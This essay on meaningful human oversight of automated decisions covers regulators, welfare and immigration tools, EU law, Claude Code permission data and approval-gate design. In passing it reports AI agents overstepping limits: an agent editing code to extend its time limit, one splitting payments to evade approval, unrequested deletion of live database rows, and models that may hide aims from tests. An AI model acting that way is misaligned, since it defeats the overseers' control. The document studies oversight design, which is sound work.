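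Sometimes the people described as overseers have no such power, even formally. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the TechDispatch notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### The cost of refusing

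Even a reviewer with full power to refuse the system's advice may find it much easier to accept. McLaughlin and Spiess modeled one reason, the extra blame for a mistake made against advice. Refusing may also take more work, which an auditor can measure by taking the same case through acceptance and refusal and counting the screens, fields and minutes each requires. It also helps to know who receives a list of rejections and which targets the reviewers have to meet.

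Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action a caseworker should consider next. Privacy International, a campaign group that spent a year obtaining documents about the tool, reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

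The longer window for rejections may be the more harmful feature, because IPIC's time limits give the least protection to a reviewer who has accepted something by mistake. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who could take back a hasty answer missed far fewer rare targets.

In November 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, decided a freedom-of-information dispute involving the Home Office. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It added that accepting a recommendation doesn't start any action, because staff still have to enter it in another system. IPIC also recommends only which case to take up next, not whether to grant an application or bail. The Commissioner accepted this account, but was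 deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents and did not investigate how caseworkers use the tool.

The extra step after an acceptance could offset some of the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting, so an auditor would have to time both through to the end. The lack of acceptance targets is reassuring, but a target for the number of cases cleared would also penalise rejections if they take longer. A user guide can encourage staff to reject even when the screen makes rejecting more work.

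In August 2025 Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second tool used in the electronic monitoring of migrants. Privacy International alleges in *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* that "design nudges" and unclear guidance lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Its account gives no outcome.

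Asking people why they reject a recommendation is acceptable in itself. Developers need to know the reasons, and the TechDispatch mentions such explanations as a normal part of an operator's procedures. However, a large difference in total effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation counts against a system.

Targets can have the same effect without any difference on the screen. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, and the agency sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the TechDispatch reports that many processed them without proper review, under policies and performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. They had the power to override the software and knew how, but checking put them behind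 on their targets.

Reviewers who can refuse a recommendation as easily as accept it may still decide badly, because they may want what their employer wants. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals for the European Commission's research centre. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

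### What the law requires

Some of the same questions matter in European law, mostly for establishing whether a decision counts as automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

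Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid all this by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement must be meaningful, which requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. These conditions correspond to the audit's questions about evidence, competence and power. If someone routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines set no minimum review time, though no one could consider all the relevant data in a second or two.

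The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A person who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection, since a lender that only receives a score usually can't explain it.

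The judgment makes acceptance rates legally relevant, because they are evidence of how strongly people rely on a score. The case concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, and it is less clear how far the reasoning extends to an office that runs its own software. The judgment also doesn't apply directly to VioGén, because a separate EU directive with a similar rule covers police work. The TechDispatch similarly recommends, as good practice, that an organisation presume a system is automated where people rely heavily on its recommendations, but states that it offers no legal interpretation.

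Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules were due to apply from August 2026 but have been postponed, and according to McClune, most global companies will have to comply by December 2027.

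McClune complains that nobody says exactly how to check whether people still decide. That is a little unfair to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which lists what an overseer must be able to do. But the article sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could comply by providing a well-designed screen even if nobody reads it.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling. The Act permits most significant automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, comment on them, contest them and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In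 its guidance on AI, which predates the Act, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority to reject it. The ICO warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

Given that warning, the organisation has to prove that people still decide, and it cannot do so if it keeps only a list of approvals.

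### Auditing the benefits office

Suppose an auditor visits the benefits office, reads the logs for one week's 1,000 recommendations, talks to the two caseworkers and watches them work.

| Question | What the auditor finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The full claim file is one click away, but the caseworkers opened only about 300 files | Available, mostly unused |
| Time | 3.6 minutes per case against the 10 needed | Bad |
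| Competence | Both know the benefit rules well, but neither can describe a typical software error | Half good |
| Power | All 40 rejections took effect, and no manager objected | Good |
| Cost | Approving a case unread takes half a minute, while each rejection needs a reason that takes six minutes to write | Bad |

The log and the stopwatch agree with each other. The caseworkers have 3,600 minutes. If they check *x* cases for 10 minutes each and approve the others unread, and also spend 240 minutes explaining 40 rejections, then:

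10*x* + 0.5(1,000 − *x*) + 240 = 3,600

This gives about 301 checks a week. Without the written reasons, the office would have time for about 326, or 25 more. This loss is worth fixing, for instance with a short list of reasons to choose from, but that would hardly change the overall result.

These caseworkers therefore still decide some cases but not others. They have real authority over the 300 or so claims whose files they open, and they use it, as the 40 rejections show. The software decides the other 700, and a caseworker adds an approval. Neither the average of 3.6 minutes per case nor the 96% acceptance rate would have revealed this difference.

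The law also applies to individual decisions. Under the GDPR guidelines, the 700 decisions would probably count as solely automated, because nobody considered the relevant data. In an EU country, the office would then need a law that authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. In Britain, it could probably continue making them if it gave claimants the safeguards in the 2025 Act, unless the decisions used health records or other sensitive data. In both places, any letter saying that a caseworker had reviewed the claim would have misled the claimant.

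Reading every file properly would take nearly six caseworkers. If the office can't hire four more, its two caseworkers can decide only about a third of the claims, and someone has to choose which ones.

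## Choosing which decisions need an explicit human choice

Putting a gate on every case doesn't remove the need to choose which cases to review, because it doesn't give caseworkers any more time. If an office receives 1,000 claims a week and can properly review only 300, the gate would hold each claim until someone clicked, and caseworkers would go on approving most of them unread.

Gating every decision may even be less safe than gating only some, because routine approvals use up attention needed for dangerous cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this for AI agents that run commands on a computer. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest-looking 64% of 125 test actions, 42% of the dangerous actions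 got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw all 125. Turan assumed this decline in reliability, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how many gates real people can handle.

People who face too many gates also switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

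### What developers approve in Claude Code

The AI company Anthropic has published figures on how people respond to frequent gates. Its tool Claude Code lets an AI agent write and run software on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the agent stops to ask permission before most actions that edit files or run commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced that most users would no longer see the prompts by default. In auto mode, a second AI model (the classifier) checks actions that could do real damage and blocks those that look dangerous.

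About 62% of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. People who turn off prompts may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

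The approval rate alone can't show whether anyone reads the prompts, but Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. The classifier then judged the same commands. Anthropic gives enough figures to reconstruct the full result:

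| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

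The table also shows that testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. That is lower than their overall rate, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for testers too. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that a person who reviews what a good automated filter allows may add very little.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

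### How far the figures can be trusted

The testers worked in a test environment, where a deleted folder would not have mattered to them, so developers protecting their own projects probably read prompts more carefully. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which testers were included in the later counts, since people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. But developers would have to catch over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier, and I doubt the artificial setting explains a gap that large.

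The classifier had an easy test too, because the commands were clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, though the company has since strengthened it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of project. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so a mode that set off more harmless flags would look safer than it was.

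Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the company's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The outside firms that Anthropic names in its August article tested how well the classifier resists attacks, not how attentive human reviewers are. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, accepts that constant requests to click "OK" don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% of commands that the classifier let through and wants more independent confirmation that it can resist malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

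*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The rate was almost as high among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%). Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, as the rate was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who had not. The survey relies on self-reports and didn't measure how many dangerous actions developers caught, but its findings make it hard to dismiss Anthropic's result as peculiar to paid testers.

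Claude Code users behave very differently when the agent presents a plan for approval before starting work. They reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. It is tempting to conclude that people pay attention when gates are rare, but plans differ from prompts in other ways:

- **Information.** *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and displays of changed lines as the most informative things that users approve. A raw command on one line is among the least.
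- **Who usually decides.** In about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).
- **The meaning of a rejection.** A developer may reject a sound plan because they would prefer a different one, which takes no skill at spotting danger.

The 39% figure is therefore a better argument for placing gates where people already have a view than for making prompts rarer. It doesn't show that people would catch dangerous commands if they saw fewer prompts. In the benefits office, a caseworker might have little to add to 200 separate calculations of irregular income but have a firm opinion on the method used for all of them.

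Anthropic made auto mode the default but still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on). The tool's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, suggests manual mode for sensitive work. It also lists some actions that no mode approves automatically, including certain deletions of critical folders, although users can turn off the prompt for those deletions. One cloud engineer Vorwerck interviewed checks every action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

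This advice assumes that people review a few important actions much better than they review a long stream of prompts. That is plausible, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test it.

### Rating the decisions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action of an agent, and recommends using risk, reversibility and sensitivity to choose where a human should decide. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also suggests involving a person when a task needs human authority, contextual judgement or a clearer statement of what the user wants. An office can apply these suggestions by asking four questions about each kind of decision.

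The office first has to list the decisions. The list should include those hidden in the software's settings, such as what happens when a document is missing, because one setting can affect more claimants than a week of refusals.

Whether a decision needs an explicit human choice depends partly on whether someone can reverse it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a gate for irreversible actions would rarely stop an agent. But an AI model made the estimate, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is often easy. Benefits decisions are harder to undo. A refusal can be overturned, but only if the claimant appeals, and paying the missed benefits later doesn't undo an eviction.

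People may disagree more than they expect about how bad a mistake would be. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing different reviewers. It called 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as the "cautious" one. Human raters might differ less, but it still makes sense for two people to rate the list separately and then discuss their differences. The scale can be simple. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that very coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

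One consideration is whether the decision depends on values. For example, whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline depends partly on how forgiving the office should be, and more data won't settle that.

A decision is a better candidate for an explicit human choice if a person can see errors that the machine misses. A caseworker who phones a claimant may learn something that isn't in the file, but is unlikely to add up payslips more accurately than software. Software can sometimes have information that a person lacks, too. The AI reviewer in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) receives a report of what a command does, including anything it sets up to run later, which someone reading only the command could easily overlook. But Anthropic's classifier often misjudged what the user had agreed to, which the user knows best.

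The benefits office might rate its weekly recommendations like this:

| Recommendation | Per week | Reversible? | Harm if wrong | Depends on values? | Can a caseworker add something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an existing payment | 60 | Partly | High | Somewhat | Yes, by phoning |
| Refuse a new claim | 240 | Partly | High | Somewhat | Yes, by phoning |
| Change an amount | 200 | Yes | Low | Rarely | Rarely |
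| Award a claim | 350 | Mostly | Low | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Ask for a document | 150 | Yes | Low | No | Rarely |

Combining the ratings into a single score would hide important differences. If a mistake would be severe but a caseworker cannot spot it, a gate offers little protection, and a second automated check or a delay before the decision takes effect may work better. A decision that depends on values needs a person even if the software never makes a factual mistake.

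### Spending 300 reviews

The office's two caseworkers have 60 hours (3,600 minutes) a week between them. Each gated case takes 12 minutes, 10 for the check and 2 to record the decision, so they can decide 3,600 ÷ 12 = 300 cases a week. The other 700 recommendations take effect without a caseworker's decision, where the law allows that.

Stopped payments and refusals come to exactly 300 in this example. A real list will often be too long, and the office then has to shorten it or hire someone, because cutting the time for each review would bring back the original problem.

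Instead of choosing cases by stakes, the office could review the 300 in which the software is least confident, or 300 at random. To compare the three methods, suppose that 10 of the week's 30 errors are among the refusals and stopped payments and cost the claimant £2,000 each, while the other 20 cost £100 each. Suppose also that the software's 300 least confident cases contain 18 errors, including 6 of the £2,000 errors. Reviewers still catch 80% of the errors in the cases they review.

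| How the office picks 300 cases | Errors caught | Serious errors caught | Loss prevented, out of £22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.2 | 2.4 | £5,280 |
| By the software's uncertainty | 14.4 | 4.8 | £10,560 |
| By stakes | 8 | 8 | £16,000 |

Choosing decisions by their stakes prevents the most loss, even though it catches fewer errors than choosing by uncertainty. With these figures, stakes remain the better guide as long as a serious error causes more than three times as much loss as an ordinary one.

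An office with good data could combine the two by multiplying each case's probability of error by how serious the error would be, then reviewing the cases with the highest results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule, which refers an action to a person if the chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds a limit. The rule doesn't control the number of referrals, so the office would have to adjust the thresholds until they produced about 300 a week.

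Each method misses some cases. Choosing by stakes misses small errors that add up. In a test scenario in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent split a payment into pieces too small to need approval. This always worked unless there was a limit on the total, which stopped it every time. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military AI agents, sets a similar limit on irreversible actions. Each action is scored from 0 to 1 for irreversibility, and the agent must stop for a person's authorisation when the running total reaches the limit. The benefits office could likewise add up each claimant's small deductions and require a human choice on the next one once the total passes a certain amount.

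Sending caseworkers only the cases where the software reports low confidence misses the errors it makes with high confidence. An update could cause it to misread every payslip of a new type with high confidence, and none of those cases would reach a caseworker.

Random selection misses about 70% of errors of every kind, but it is the only one of the three methods that gives a representative sample of the cases nobody would otherwise review. The office could set aside 30 of its 300 weekly reviews for a random sample of the 700 ungated cases. In 13 weeks it would examine 390 of them and, at the example's error rates, find about nine errors. However, 30 refusals would go unreviewed each week, letting through up to one more serious error. That is probably an acceptable trade-off at first, when the office is only guessing that the serious errors are among the refusals.

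### Decisions reserved for people

So far, the main reason to gate a decision has been that a person might improve it. That reason weakens as the software gets better, but some decisions may belong with people however good the software becomes.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose a list of such "non-delegable" decisions. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, are concerned about companies that hand their own research over to AI agents. Human attention is already scarce at these companies. They report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

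Their criterion is whether a wrong decision would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects. Candidates include approving an expensive training run, releasing a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and pausing development because of a risk. Companies would also report any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. They would also report how they make sure that the people in charge form their own judgement, for example by testing whether those people override deliberately flawed proposals. The proposal lets companies choose which decisions to reserve, though it suggests that policymakers develop a common taxonomy. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't said which.

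This is stricter than the approach in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, under which approval requirements can relax as agents prove reliable. A good record is useful evidence for frequent decisions whose results are soon visible, but much weaker evidence for the release of a new model, which happens rarely. Pistillo and colleagues add that AI models are getting better at recognising tests and hiding bad aims, so an agent could build up a good record and still be dangerous. If that agent could approve its own successor, the same fault could carry over into a more capable model.

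Another reason to reserve a decision for a person, separate from avoiding bad outcomes, is *legitimacy*, meaning that the person who decides has the right to do so and has to answer for the result. Suppose the benefits office has to choose how many honest claimants it is willing to refuse in order to stop one fraudulent claim. Software may predict the consequences of each choice better than any official, but a prediction can't settle which consequences are acceptable. The public can question or replace an official who sets the number too high, and a court can ask that official for reasons. Where the EU's GDPR gives people a right to human intervention, it makes no exception even for software that is usually correct.

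Under this principle, a caseworker may wrongly refuse a claimant whom the software would have paid, and knowing that a human decided will be little comfort to the claimant. If reviewers overturn enough correct recommendations, a gate can increase the total number of errors. The office can limit this harm by having people set the rules and decide appeals, while software handles most other individual cases. The office changes its rules only a few times a year, so the people responsible can spend days on each change instead of 12 minutes.

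A gate doesn't work if the person merely signs, because nobody can then explain the decision. It also helps to record whether each gate exists for accuracy or for legitimacy. An office can remove an accuracy gate once its software reliably outperforms the reviewers, but better software is no reason to remove a legitimacy gate.

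## Building a gate that nothing passes without a choice

Once an office has chosen which decisions need a person, it has to hold each one until that person makes it, and an ordinary confirmation box may not do that. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a study based on interviews with hospital managers and prescribers, distinguishes several kinds of on-screen alert. Prescribers can ignore a passive alert and can close a "soft stop" without deciding anything, but they must respond to a "hard stop" before they can continue. On some of the hospitals' pop-ups, prescribers only had to tick yes or no to say whether they were complying with the law, which did not require a decision about the patient.

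A *soft prompt* is a request for confirmation that people can dismiss, skip or leave to time out. A hard gate removes those exits. It works in five steps:

1. The system holds the requested action.
2. The screen shows exactly what the action would do and the evidence for and against it.
3. A named person chooses, and refusing is one of the choices.
4. The system records the choice, the person, the time and the evidence on the screen.
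5. The system carries out the chosen action and nothing else.

Some designs also make the person record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

### Five rules for the gate

The screen should open with no answer selected, because people tend to keep whatever a form already contains. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) cites research on American companies that automatically enrol new staff in a retirement savings plan. About three-quarters of participants initially kept both the contribution rate and the investments the company had picked. If "approve" is already highlighted, a caseworker can approve a case by pressing Enter without thinking about it, and the log will look the same as if they had.

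If nobody responds, the system should default to a safe state, meaning the one that does least harm if nobody looks at the case for a week. When the software recommends stopping someone's benefit, the safe state is to keep paying. The log should list the case as undecided, since nobody has chosen to continue the payment either. Doing nothing isn't always safe. A new claimant waiting in a queue has no money, so the safe state there might be a small interim payment. A "remind me later" button fits this rule if the action stays on hold, but it may not help much. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that postponing an alert saved clinicians no time compared with completing it, partly because the alert came back.

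Refusing should take no more effort than accepting. Olson's *Risks of Cockpit Automation* cites a study of pilots of highly computerised aircraft. More than 75% of the problems they reported with overriding the automation were with reprogramming it, and the rest were with taking manual control. The Home Office tool that asks officials to explain rejections but not acceptances has a milder version of this fault. Counting clicks can miss the extra effort, for example when a refused case returns to the same caseworker's queue but an approved one doesn't.

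An approval should cover one stated action and lapse if that action changes. Olson describes a flight computer that deletes a plane's stored altitude restrictions when the pilot enters a new runway, because its designers assumed that the pilot would want to plan a new descent. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the plane to obey those restrictions, but pilots, who chose only to change the runway, often don't notice that the restrictions are gone. In the benefits office, an approval should name one claimant, one payment, one amount and one date. Just before acting, the payment system should compare the action with the approved text and send the case back if anything differs or if a new document has arrived.

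Finally, the system has to enforce the hold whatever the recommendation software does. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI agent that runs its own experiments. When experiments exceeded the testers' time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend it. An instruction to ask a caseworker first is equally weak if the recommendation software can reach the payment system by itself. The office should therefore give that software no access to payments, and set up the payment system to act only on instructions that carry a caseworker's recorded approval.

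### Consent and exception in the Patriot shootings

These rules make the machine wait for consent. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the US Army's Patriot air defence system can work by consent, firing only if an operator authorises it (semi-automatic mode), or by exception, firing unless an operator stops it (automatic mode). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three people.

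Accounts differ on how much the Patriot crew decided in the Tornado case. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew launched the missile themselves and had about a minute to decide. Their screen showed the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, most likely because of a power failure that the aircrew couldn't see. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had little information about the surrounding airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

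Whether the crew consented or just didn't object, they had little evidence with which to check the symbol on the screen. A gate would have required them to press a button without giving them more time or information. People often cite the Tornado case as support for requiring consent rather than letting the system act unless someone objects, but the support is therefore weak.

The F/A-18 case is more relevant to gates because it happened after the Army had improvised one. After the first shooting, Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a "second look" before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only meant to prepare, but because the batteries were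 in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent target, the missile found the F/A-18.

The standby setting held the action, but it did so by holding the launchers rather than a particular shot, so anyone who released it for any reason also released any action the system had pending. No one was asked whether to fire at that track. A gate that followed the rule about one stated action would have required a named person to decide that, and an order to get ready would not have counted as that decision. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley considers unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

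Trusting the system seemed reasonable partly because its mistakes were rare relative to the number of flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US units fired on only 11 targets, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of their engagements. An operator who judged the system by its record over all flights would have greatly overestimated how often it was right when it was about to fire.

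Management by exception also had a purpose. All nine missile engagements were successes or probable successes, and Hawley thinks a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in each step. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing at anything without its specific authorisation. This was a strict form of consent, and Hawley writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, along with new software, displays and training to make it possible. Consent suits decisions that can wait, but when waiting is also dangerous, requiring it replaces the risk of a wrong action with the risk of acting too late.

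### Why pilots approve the wrong thing

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent over management by exception. The reason they cited most often was control. Their preference shifted towards exception when they had little time, a heavy workload or a less critical task. About 78% said automation had surprised them at some point.

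Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent works in practice. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents under instructions from air traffic control, and could reject the actions the automation proposed in response. Every descent contained a conflict, in which either the instructions had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry one out wrongly. Pilots often failed to spot the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the action go ahead. They were particularly bad at spotting faults in how the automation would carry out an instruction, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

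Nothing happened without the pilots' agreement, but they lacked a clear idea of what they were agreeing to. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting what it would do next.

Automation can also remove the knowledge a person needs to refuse sensibly. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which some pilots used a system that loaded instructions from the ground directly into the flight computers. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude higher than their current one. When the plane climbed, they reacted late or in the wrong way, for example by trying to fix an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

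A caseworker could make the same mistake. Suppose the software recommends ending a housing payment, and ending it also cancels the family's free school meals. The caseworker may check the housing rules carefully, agree, and never learn about the meals. The approval screen should therefore list everything that will change, with the least expected effects at the top. Showing the claimant's situation before and after the action would also help, so that the caseworker doesn't have to work out the consequences from the name of a button.

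### What a compulsory choice changes

There is better evidence that compulsory questions get people to make a decision at all. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that, until November 1997, required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. The company then replaced the form with a telephone number that employees could call at any time to enrol. It did this for administrative convenience and didn't expect enrolment to change.

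| Time since joining | Enrolled or gap in enrolment |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 69% of those who got the form, 41% of those who got the number |
| 24 months | Gap of 17 percentage points |
| 42 months | Gap of 5 percentage points |

Employees with the phone number took 30 months to reach the enrolment rate that employees with the form had at three months, so the groups differed mostly in when people decided. The form didn't seem to make people choose more carelessly. On average, employees with the form immediately chose savings rates close to those that similar colleagues reached 30 months after joining, and their choices had less unexplained variation. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller variation might instead mean people made less use of what they knew about their own finances.

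The comparison isn't a randomised experiment. The company changed from paper to telephone when it dropped the compulsory question, and it also altered other features of the plan. Carroll and colleagues think those other changes made the plan more attractive, in which case the true effect of the question was larger than the comparison shows.

The company treated a missing form as a refusal to join, though it didn't advertise this, so the form wasn't quite a hard gate. Yet only 5% of new employees failed to return it. The form came in a packet with legally required ones, and the personnel department reminded anyone who forgot. If an office wants to keep undecided cases from piling up, a deadline and a reminder may matter as much as the locked button.

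In Carroll and colleagues' model, a compulsory choice is better than a default when people differ widely in what suits them and tend to put off deciding. A default is better for people who don't understand the choice. The study can't show that compulsory choices help people catch errors, because there was no wrong answer for employees to catch. The employees also answered only once, about their own money, whereas a caseworker at the benefits office would answer 300 times a week about other people's.

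### When the gate does the damage

In 2010 Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a much tougher barrier, involving 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. For one group, the prescribing software showed a "nearly hard stop" alert when a clinician ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a common antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. To get past the alert, the clinician usually had to call the pharmacy. The other group worked under the hospitals' standard practice.

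Among about 8,800 prescriptions for either drug, 342 set off an alert, according to Penn Medicine. Clinicians gave the desired response, which was not reordering the drug within 10 minutes, in 57.2% of cases in the near-hard-stop group and 13.5% in the other group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. None came to harm. Since the 342 alerts were split between the two groups, those four delays amount to more than one for every 86 alerts in the near-hard-stop group.

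The fourfold improvement shows that a barrier can change what people do, but it doesn't show that they thought harder. Clinicians could follow the alert with no work, but had to make a phone call to reject it. Some who didn't have time to call may have dropped a drug they still believed was right. The desired response also measured whether clinicians followed the alert, not whether patients' health improved. An office that added the same barrier to rejecting recommendations would see its acceptance rate rise, and might mistake that for better decisions.

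Strom's alert therefore broke the rule about equal effort. A symmetrical gate would have required every clinician to choose between keeping the drug and dropping it, with either choice taking the same effort. It might have changed fewer prescriptions, and it could still have delayed treatment, because the patient waits during any hold.

Later reviews generally support interrupting clinicians, but with caution. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) finds that randomised trials support only alerts that interrupt the clinician. Passive alerts also had positive results, but only in non-randomised studies. The review cites the near hard stop as a warning about unintended consequences and calls the treatment delays it caused clinically important. In *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a 2025 review of attempts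 to reduce unnecessary tests and treatments, only 12 of the 28 studies of alerts had favourable results. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hard stops that clinicians can get past by calling a pharmacist or specialist, as they could with the Philadelphia alert.

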